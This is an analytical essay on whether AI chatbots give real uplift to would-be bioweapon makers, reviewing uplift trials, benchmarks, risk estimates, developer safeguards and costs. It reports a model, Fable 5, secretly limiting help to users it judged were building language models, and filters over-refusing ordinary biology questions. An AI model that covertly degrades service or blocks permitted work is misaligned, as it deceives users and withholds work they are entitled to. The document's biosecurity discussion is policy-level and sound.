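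The post-2001 biodefense field mattered more for how the companies tested the danger. When Anthropic wanted an assessment, the available experts were people like Casagrande, who thought of an attack as a series of steps with a knowledge gap at each. An examiner can easily test a chatbot for that knowledge by asking it questions. Testing whether correct answers would let somebody make a weapon is much harder, and for the first two years the companies set their thresholds with little evidence about it.

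## What the evidence shows about AI help for would-be attackers

*Uplift* is how much an AI system improves a person's performance on a harmful or dual-use task compared with other available tools. The comparison matters because an attacker can already use search engines, textbooks and videos. The 2023 MIT classroom exercise, in which students asked chatbots about pandemic viruses, had no comparison group working without a chatbot. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers still took the result as a sign that chatbots would make such viruses widely accessible.

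That conclusion spread widely. *Propaganda or Science*, a critical essay from the same year, checked every source on biological risk in a policy paper about the dangers of openly releasing powerful models. The sources all led back to this one experiment, except for statements by AI companies that did not show their data.

In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI added the missing comparison with people using only the internet. RAND asked 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and chatbots to plan an attack in teams, and randomly assigned some teams a chatbot in addition to the internet. Those teams did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half undergraduates, and found at most a mild gain that could have been due to chance. Trials of this size would miss a modest gain, so neither result shows that there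 was none.

Peppin and colleagues reviewed this work at the end of 2024 and concluded that it did not support the popular alarm. They criticized the studies for using small samples, the companies for publishing few details, and the field for relying on one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, in most of the studies. Their main objection was that every study measured access to information, which is an early step in an attack that also requires materials, laboratory skill and a way to release the agent. Nobody had tested whether better information made success at the later steps more likely. They wanted researchers to examine every step and to pay more attention to AI models built specifically for biology. Their criticisms of method still apply to many studies, but their conclusion about the danger was based on models that developers have since replaced several times.

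### Tests of knowledge

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, published in spring 2025, was an attempt to measure something closer to laboratory skill. Its questions, often with an image, ask for help with virology experiments that have gone wrong, and the answerer must pick every correct statement from a list. SecureBio wrote them so that a web search would not turn up the answers. Expert virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet, averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026) and did better than 94% of the experts.

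The result shows that a model can give better written advice than most specialists once someone has described the problem accurately. A beginner in a lab must also notice that something is wrong, describe it, and carry out the advice. Ho and Berg (2025) argue in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a poor score on such a test would be reassuring but a good one is ambiguous. The higher scores of 2026 models are still ambiguous.

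In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though this comparison somewhat favors the novices because the experts had no AI and at most half an hour per question. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

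Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the developers' safeguards. Developers have since tightened those safeguards, so the figure may no longer hold.

### Planning trials

Anthropic based its May 2025 decision to strengthen its safeguards partly on a trial of attack planning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

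*Claude 4*, an online primer on the model, reports that the internet group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each give or take 13 points. The second average is about 2.5 times the first. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 was acceptable, but judged this result too close to that limit to rule out the danger. The ratio for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, was 1.7.

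Ho and Berg objected that Anthropic had published neither its marking scheme nor the reasoning behind its limits. The company had set a ratio of 5 as the threshold for "significant additional risk". Five times 25% is 125%, so if scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached that ratio. Even so, Ho and Berg thought the company was largely justified in acting, because the evidence could not exclude a serious risk.

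The 38-point gap is the strongest published sign that a model helps novices plan, although it comes from very few people and doesn't show whether their plans would have worked. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports that experts who probed the two Claude 4 models noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the process. Both models also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

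The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the American AI company Reflection, describes a newer trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either the company's 2026 model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material uplift. The data can't support such a firm conclusion, because the company also reports that the sample was very small, one result was extreme and the results were not statistically significant. Comparing the two models helps in judging whether releasing Beam adds risk, but it wouldn't reveal help that both give equally.

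### Trials in a laboratory

In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign that access to Claude improved performance, though everyone did surprisingly well.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports another pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without it.

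If the chatbot made no difference, luck alone would give its users a lead that large about one time in four on the first attempt and one time in two after the second. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are weak evidence of how a person would do alone. The researchers saw the pilot mainly as a help in designing later studies. In early versions, a chatbot that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

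*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a nonprofit, and the funders included Sentinel Bio and the AI companies' own Frontier Model Forum. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

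The participants worked alone for eight weeks, four hours a day, on five tasks that used safe materials and imitated the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The researchers chose completion of the three core tasks as their main measure in advance. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

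The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against the very large effect the researchers had planned for, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

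Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as tentative.

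Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those with AI found the AI less helpful by the eighth week than in the second, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped them. The models gave good instructions for routine procedures but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and beginners could not spot these errors.

The trial's results may overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. The trial supplied a working laboratory and its materials, and participants did each task separately, so a real project would be harder. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and would probably be more motivated than a paid volunteer.

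The models in the trial are also out of date. The newest came out in August 2025, and no laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model appears to have been published by November 2026. Reflection says it has begun some such trials.

### Is tacit knowledge overrated?

Many critics of the concern about AI and bioweapons argue that attackers would lack tacit knowledge, but Brent and McKelvey think analysts overrate this barrier. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that makes the same case and also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested that people may call knowledge tacit because nobody can keep so many scattered details in mind without years of experience, whereas a model can.

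The laboratory trials support part of this reply. The Active Site researchers expected beginners to find cell culture difficult, because scientists usually learn it from a colleague. More than half of the people without AI managed it. That weakens the claim that novices cannot learn hands-on skills on their own, but it also makes the chatbot less important, since they apparently learned from videos. Fewer than one participant in 16 completed all three core tasks, so accurate guidance did not reliably lead to a working result, at least with the models of mid-2025.

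Chan and colleagues expect people who already have some training to gain more from AI, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. Consistent with this, Transformer reported that in tests, two newer models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, sped up experts but confused novices. Most of the biosecurity specialists interviewed for the article worried more about sophisticated actors than about beginners. But the laboratory trials recruited only novices, so they did not test the people these specialists worry about most.

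In experiments that Chan and colleagues cite, a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. A would-be attacker would still need access to such a robot, which today mostly means working somewhere that has one.

### Two estimates of the risk

Some researchers have tried to turn such evidence into probabilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

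1. The median specialist put the existing risk at 0.3% a year, or about 3% over ten years.
2. Supposing that AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5% a year, or 14% over ten years.
3. Supposing also that AI developers adopted safeguards and governments made DNA screening compulsory, it fell to 0.4% a year, or about 4% over ten years.

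If an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the expected deaths would be 300, 1,500 and 400 a year, and larger epidemics would raise all three figures. "Human-caused" also covers more than terrorism, since it would naturally include a laboratory accident.

The median respondent did not expect models to match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers then measured the human teams and found that models had already matched them. The forecast also depended on other abilities, so this result does not mean that the risk is now 1.5%. Respondents who learn of this result could reasonably raise their estimate or decide that the test measures less than they had assumed. The third figure is encouraging, but it assumes compulsory screening, which the American policy of November 2026 only partly provides.

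Anterola and colleagues gave no estimate of expected harm for biology, but Luca Righetti, also a senior author of the Active Site trial, had offered one in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He modelled one kind of attack, in which a lone person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six inputs: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past the authorities, the share who would try in a given year, how often an attempt would cause an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill.

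| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, without AI help | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI help | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would get past the authorities | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try each year, without AI help | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
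| Would try each year, with AI help | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Resulting attempts a year, without AI help | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.0007 |
| Resulting attempts a year, with AI help | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

The last two rows come from multiplying the others. (Righetti labels the 67% and 33% as the shares who would be stopped, but his published totals fit better if they are the shares who would get through.) Adding across the columns gives 0.0087 attempts a year without AI help and 0.069 with it. He assumes one in five attempts causes an epidemic, so the yearly risk is about 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it. His own figures, 0.15% and 1.0%, differ because he drew each input from a range of values thousands of times and reported the median result. 90% of the simulated results fell between 0.02% and 1.4% without AI, and between 0.15% and 13% with it.

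He estimated that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. His median result is 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it. The difference of 12,000 deaths is equivalent to about $100 billion, which matches OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But expected harm is an average, which the worst outcomes pull above the median. Multiplying his central risk of 1.05% by 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 a year, so on his own assumptions 12,000 is probably too low.

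The assumptions are the weak point. Biologists with PhDs account for about 70% of the attempts in the table without AI, but graduates without that training account for more than 60% with it. Most of the added risk therefore depends on two guesses: that models will let another 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and that the share of capable people who want to do so will double. If AI helped only the biologists, the yearly risk would be about 0.3%.

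The Active Site trial bears on the first guess. Its AI group completed the core tasks slightly less often than the other group, and a rough calculation from the counts suggests that a true gain of more than about seven percentage points is unlikely. The tasks were also simpler than building influenza, so models from mid-2025 had probably not reached Righetti's threshold. Nobody has published a trial that would show whether 2026 models have reached it.

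Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their medians were 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it, or 2,000 and 8,000 deaths. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the reviewers used the same model and the same scarce data. It is especially hard to know how many people would try. Righetti's figure for biologists implies that one of them would try to make such a virus about every 22 years. The nearest American precedent, the anthrax letters, did not involve a virus.

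### Attempts that developers have disclosed

The five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 concerned professional research. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, they covered work on chikungunya (a mosquito-borne virus), bird flu, the virus family that includes smallpox, and toxins. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that described the researchers as civilians, although the work was to take place at a military institute.

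In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments. Filters kept the researcher from using the more capable models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave only limited uplift, mostly in data analysis and study design. The company banned the accounts behind all five cases, though the operator in the chikungunya case later regained access under new identities.

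These cases do not establish that anyone intended to build a weapon. The same experiments can lead to vaccines, and Anthropic's head of threat intelligence says users rarely ask for a weapon outright (Leong 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). The cases also do not show how common such use is. Anthropic says they were its most notable cases, not typical misuse (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

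Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgements because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Anthropic also cannot see what people do with models they run on their own computers. The cases provide little evidence about the danger from novices, since the people involved already had training and some had access to laboratories. They may be better evidence for the specialists' worry about sophisticated actors, but they do not show that Claude let anyone do something they could not otherwise have done.

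Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* notes that none of the biological cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* quotes the company as saying that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could not give the same assurance about its current models.

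## How the costs and institutions differ between biodefense and AI

In 2026 Anthropic decided largely by itself how much biology its strongest models would discuss, and revised that decision within two months. After 2001 Congress voted on biodefense funding every year and passed the laws on who could keep anthrax. The AI effort can therefore be corrected much faster, but fewer outsiders have the power to demand an explanation.

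| | Biodefense after 2001 | AI safeguards against bioweapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Congress votes the money and federal agencies spend it | Each developer, under laws that mostly require it to assess and report risks |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Developers and their customers, with grantmakers paying some of the testers |
| Yearly cost | About $6 billion for civilian programmes | No published total |
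| Who checks | GAO, congressional committees, expert panels | Mostly the developers, plus outside researchers who test public models |
| What outsiders can test | Little, because claims about terrorists rested on secret intelligence | How any public model answers |
| How long a reversal takes | Years for a laboratory or a programme | Days or weeks for a filter, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it |

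### Who decides and who pays

The European and Californian rules leave the strength of the safeguards mostly to the companies. Anthropic has used that freedom to change its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the company's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might have had to declare the threshold crossed. The change may be sensible, since "significantly help" is vague, but an agency changing the list of select agents must first publish its proposal and invite objections.

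The government still has some influence over developers as a customer. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still in court (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The dispute did not concern biology, but it suggests that a president who disliked a company's biological safeguards could make them expensive to keep.

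Taxpayers both fund biodefense and benefit from it. An AI developer pays for its safeguards, but other people would suffer most of the loss if those safeguards failed. Anthropic warned in the October 2026 prospectus for its public share sale that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Press reports before the sale put the company's likely value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so it could not pay for the $6.5 trillion loss from a million deaths, even if a court ordered it to. A firm in that position has too little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Biodefense agencies had nearly the opposite incentive, because they spent other people's money and the size of the danger justified their budgets.

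### What the safeguards cost

No developer appears to have published what it spends on biological safety or how many people work on it. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi, but there is no public count of how many work on biology.

The best figures are for the computing cost of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation and block dangerous answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reported that their first version added 23.7% to the cost of running a model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system more than 40 times cheaper than a version that cost about 50% more than the first, so it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to The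 Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Even if the company had used all of it to answer customers, classifiers at 1% would have cost about $90 million, or $180 million a year. The real figure is probably well below that, since training also takes a lot of computing. The $180 million upper limit, which covers one company and one kind of safeguard, is somewhat more than the yearly cost of BioWatch, the network of air samplers, and about a thirtieth of the civilian biodefense budget.

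Testing the classifiers also took little labor. People spent about 1,700 hours in total trying to break the newer system, which is less than one person's working year.

Delaying a release can cost far more. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If not having its newest model had reduced sales by a tenth, each week of waiting would have cost about $130 million, more than half a year of classifiers at the ceiling above. The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, but gives no cost.

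Anthropic's decision to block biology questions shifted the burden from the company to its users. When the filter stopped a question, a less capable model answered instead. Silicon Canals complained that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without a switch to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch." The company narrowed the filter in August and reported about 85% fewer of these substitutions. If nearly every biology question had triggered the filter before, about 15% still did. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. It now offers approved life scientists models with looser filters. Nobody has measured how much the restrictions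 have slowed research.

Published refusal rates can understate this burden because they cover all traffic, and most people who use a chatbot are not asking about biology. The first classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is 19 conversations, and the newer system flagged 0.05% of traffic. If one conversation in a hundred concerned biology and all the extra refusals and flags fell there, they would affect 38% and 5% of biology conversations, respectively.

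*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) tested 52 models on 542 questions written by specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them, or at least answer them only for vetted scientists, and should answer the other 144. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the first group, the highest share of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most models answered over 98%. The test deliberately includes harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, and the most cautious models' mistaken refusals were mostly on these, so an ordinary biology student would be refused less often than these figures suggest.

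The trade-off can change. Between May and July 2026, the share of risky questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to the harmless ones hardly changed.

Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would do a different kind of harm. They would take away the best option for hospitals and laboratories that cannot send their data to an outside company, and for researchers who need to examine a model's inner workings. *Propaganda or Science* argues that if such models sped up the cure of several cancers, the benefit could easily outweigh a hundred attacks like the anthrax letters. A hundred such attacks would kill 500 people, while cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year.

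The anthrax letters are too small a comparison, since people who want limits are worried about epidemics. But the argument also holds for a larger death toll. Righetti's median estimate was that AI help might cause 12,000 extra deaths a year. Even if open models were responsible for all of them, preventing 2% of American cancer deaths would save as many lives. The argument still lacks evidence that open models would bring cures that closed ones would not.

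Biology may also draw attention away from other AI dangers. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation alongside CBRN threats, but such frameworks give less weight to everyday harms. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) describes users whom chatbots have drawn into delusions, and cites Anthropic's own warning that the effects of regular use on mental health are not fully understood. AI has already been used in cyberattacks, whereas Anthropic's prospectus says its misuse in biology could do even greater harm. No developer has published how it divides its safety staff among these problems, so the extent of any diversion is unknown.

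### Who gains from alarm

Emergent BioSolutions shows how much a biodefense contractor could gain from fear of an attack. For years it was the only company with a licensed anthrax vaccine in the United States, and its main customer was the federal government, which bought the vaccine because officials were worried about anthrax. Congressional investigators reported in 2021 that the vaccine had taken up nearly half of the national stockpile's budget for a decade, and that the company had raised its price by 800% since 1998.

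AI developers have no comparable customer for their biological safeguards, and strict safeguards can drive customers away. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all users' prompts to its strongest models, and the answers, for 30 days, mainly to detect cyberattacks. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company admitted the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI let eligible customers of its most advanced models opt out of data retention. thezvi lists Anthropic's policy among the problems the company faced in the third quarter, when its growth slowed. In November, days after selling shares to the public, Anthropic announced that business customers could store the data themselves.

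Critics reply that warnings are good publicity. The State of AI, an online publication, argues that existential risk has been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, because the topic sets it apart from rivals and attracts staff. One researcher who joined because of that reputation resigned within the year with a public warning about AI. But he also said that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, though hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead.

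Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives Anthropic some reason to be candid in it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risks, against 38 in SpaceX's filing. But a long list of risks also protects a company from lawsuits, so its length is weak evidence of sincerity. The blogger thezvi, who takes the dangers of AI seriously, thought Anthropic's filing played them down, along with the company's willingness to pay for safety. If alarm helped to sell shares, the company would have had good reason to stress the dangers there.

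The other suspicion is that safeguards let established firms burden their rivals, and one incident supports it. When Fable 5 detected that someone was using it to build advanced language models, it limited its help without telling them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to avoid speeding up the actors most willing to break its terms. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it. This wasn't a biological safeguard, but a company could restrict its models in the same way and call it one. Limits on open-weight models would also help companies that sell access to closed ones.

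The evidence on lobbying suggests the opposite. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, after what Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* calls a public relations blitz by the technology industry. Large developers would have been unlikely to fight the bill if they had expected it mainly to hurt their smaller competitors. Anthropic also warned investors that its public positions on safety could bring political backlash or "disproportionate regulatory action", according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*.

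Publicity explains AI companies' warnings about biology better than it explains their filters. A company that only wanted attention could issue warnings without blocking its paying customers, especially in a field it describes as AI's greatest opportunity to do good. Once the filters existed, commercial pressure worked mostly towards loosening them, whereas biodefense agencies rarely had customers who complained that they were doing too much.

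### Risks that the safety work creates

AI developers have created their own population of insiders, much as the expansion of high-containment laboratories did.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models and probe them for weaknesses. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logs. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and held around 133 million exchanges. By comparison, the select-agent programme had cleared 15,300 laboratory staff by early 2009, after FBI checks. Outside vendors vetted Anthropic's contractors, and the company admits that many of those vendors could not have stopped even an attacker seeking help with known weapons.

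When Anthropic found the gap, it had another model search the transcripts, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which people were supposed to ask dangerous questions. Staff read the other 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did no harm, but it also concluded that similar problems it does not know about are now more likely. Separately, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without its biological filters.

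An unfiltered chatbot is far less dangerous than a flask of anthrax, because the user still has to do the laboratory work. Many of the contractors were also doing ordinary model training, so the exposure came from building the models as well as from making them safe. But anyone who wants to know the worst a model can do has to run it without filters, as Anthropic and the Active Site researchers did in their trials.

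Test questions carry a smaller risk. A set of questions that a model should refuse also shows what specialists consider most dangerous. Marshall and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, offer theirs to AI developers and want extra vetting before anyone else sees the riskiest part. They found one subject on which most of the 52 models answered every question, and identify it only by a code. This caution is sensible, though most of the answers are already easy to get. The most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 risky questions, but the test didn't check whether the answers were right or useful.

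Publicity might attract attackers, as American warnings apparently attracted al-Qaeda's interest in 1999. One of the papers that *Propaganda or Science* criticises makes a similar argument, that if AI assistants make laboratory work look easier, more people might try it and one of them might succeed. *Propaganda or Science* objects that online videos and textbooks could create the same impression. But press coverage has added to it. Hiebert wrote that Casagrande's box of test tubes "confirmed" that anyone with an internet connection could conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction. The laboratory trials do not support that claim. No known attacker has cited such coverage.

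### What outsiders can check and developers can undo

Outsiders could not test the American claims about Libya's germ weapons when officials made them, but Marshall and colleagues could ask all 52 models the same questions ten times each and publish the results with the companies' names. Anyone with an account and enough expertise can find out within days whether a developer has exaggerated what its public model will answer, or how safely.

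That openness has limits. The strongest evidence about dangerous ability comes from unfiltered versions that only the developer can supply, and the developer often withholds the details. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to publishing its risk reports with some redactions, but outside review of them is only an aim. A trust that helps govern Anthropic can now demand an outside audit, but according to The Next Web it has not done so. Anthropic did publish one review by its own model, which spent 24 minutes on the draft and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports." GAO's reports on biodefense were slower, but GAO did not depend on the agencies it examined. Anthropic has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which could narrow the difference if they are free to publish what they find.

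The other half of the claim is about how many people want to cause an epidemic and how capable they are. Testing a model can't measure either, and both are as hard to observe as they were in 2001.

AI developers can undo most of their measures quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's hidden restriction within days of the complaints. Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that hidden safeguards are quicker to release and block fewer innocent requests, because users cannot probe them. A finished laboratory such as Boston University's, by contrast, is expensive to abandon. AI reversals can be expensive too, and Anthropic warned investors that it might have to spend significant sums to withdraw or retrain a model already in use.

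The speed at which AI safeguards can change also makes it easy to weaken them without a public decision. In the weeks between the two rounds of SecureBio's test, the refusal rate on risky questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68% for xAI's Grok 4.20. Congress could not have changed the select-agent law that quickly or without anyone noticing.

The main exception is the release of a model's weights. A company can publish withheld weights later but cannot take back published ones, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. Even without such retraining, the best open-weight model in SecureBio's test refused only 47.1% of the risky questions. Waiting a few months therefore has value, because it leaves both choices open and can bring better evidence. Cheney ignored this value in his reading of a 1% threat. The delay still hurts people who would have used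 the model in the meantime, and the case for it weakens if another developer releases an equally capable model.

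## Whether the post-2001 precedent applies to AI-assisted bioweapons

Some sceptics apply the old critique of bioterrorism fears to AI. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, calls Leitenberg's 2005 monograph still relevant and repeats its list of what an attacker has to do, from obtaining the right strain to spreading the finished product. He grants that a chatbot without safeguards could help with the steps in between, but thinks obtaining the strain and spreading the product remain big obstacles that articles about AI always seem to leave out.

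Spelled out, the argument from precedent runs as follows:

1. After 2001, officials and experts feared terrorism with weapons of mass destruction more than the evidence warranted.
2. Identifiable habits and incentives produced the excess.
3. The same habits and incentives are at work in the concern about AI and bioweapons.
4. People should therefore discount present estimates of the danger.

### Which old fears were excessive

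The charge of exaggeration fits some of the old fears much better than others. Cohen's claim about the bag of sugar and Bolton's claim about Libya went beyond the evidence of the time, and Graham and Talent never explained how they reached "more likely than not". But the median respondent in Lugar's survey put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%, and two decades without one are only weak evidence against that estimate. Buying smallpox vaccine was a reasonable precaution even for someone who thought an attack very unlikely.

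The post-2001 precedent is much stronger evidence against the claim that a mass-casualty attack is likely soon than against the claim that one is possible and that some precautions are worthwhile.

### Accurate warnings can look the same

Warnings after 2001 were exaggerated partly because people described how bad an attack would be when the question was how likely it was, treated access to information as the ability to use it, and relied on secret intelligence. Many of the people giving the warnings also had budgets or careers that depended on the threat. Olvera sees the same incentive today. She thinks the people who understand biological risks best mostly work in laboratories and government and do not write in public, which leaves the subject to advocacy groups with reasons to stress the worst case.

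But warnings that came true also had many of these features. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins center whose founders wrote Dark Winter ran Event 201, an exercise in which a new coronavirus killed 65 million people. The organisers had an interest in the subject, and the scenario was frightening and did not depend on any estimate of probability. COVID-19 appeared within months. The CIA officers who warned in the summer of 2001 of an al-Qaeda attack also worked in secret and had budgets to protect.

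A warning that comes from people with a stake in it, or that relies on dramatic scenarios, is therefore worth checking, but these features are only weak evidence that it is false. A missing step in the reasoning is much stronger evidence. In part 13 of *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) looks for such a gap in Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. He finds that Ord's discussion of laboratory escapes, the Soviet weapons programme, amateur biology and Aum Shinrikyo consists mostly of facts that sceptics accept, and contains no argument that anyone will be able to make a pathogen that could end civilisation. He also criticises Ord for reporting the size of the Soviet stockpiles but not how far the programme fell short of a useful weapon.

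A reader of Thorstad's post objected that Ord's estimate runs to the end of the century, and that nobody can have data about amateur biology in 2085. That is true, but without such data Ord's 1 in 30 is no better supported than 1 in 3,000. Thorstad wrote about engineered pandemics in general and did not discuss chatbots. His criticism matters here because many people at AI companies and their funders share Ord's ranking of dangers. It does not apply to warnings about an epidemic on the scale of COVID-19, because they don't depend on any claim about the end of civilisation.

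### How the AI warnings compare

Some current warnings repeat the old habits. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei concedes that biological risks might seem unlikely but argues that the scale of the consequences makes them a first-class concern. He worries that if enough malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it." A year without an attack could never refute that claim, just as it could not refute the 1990s warning that an attack was a matter of "not if but when."

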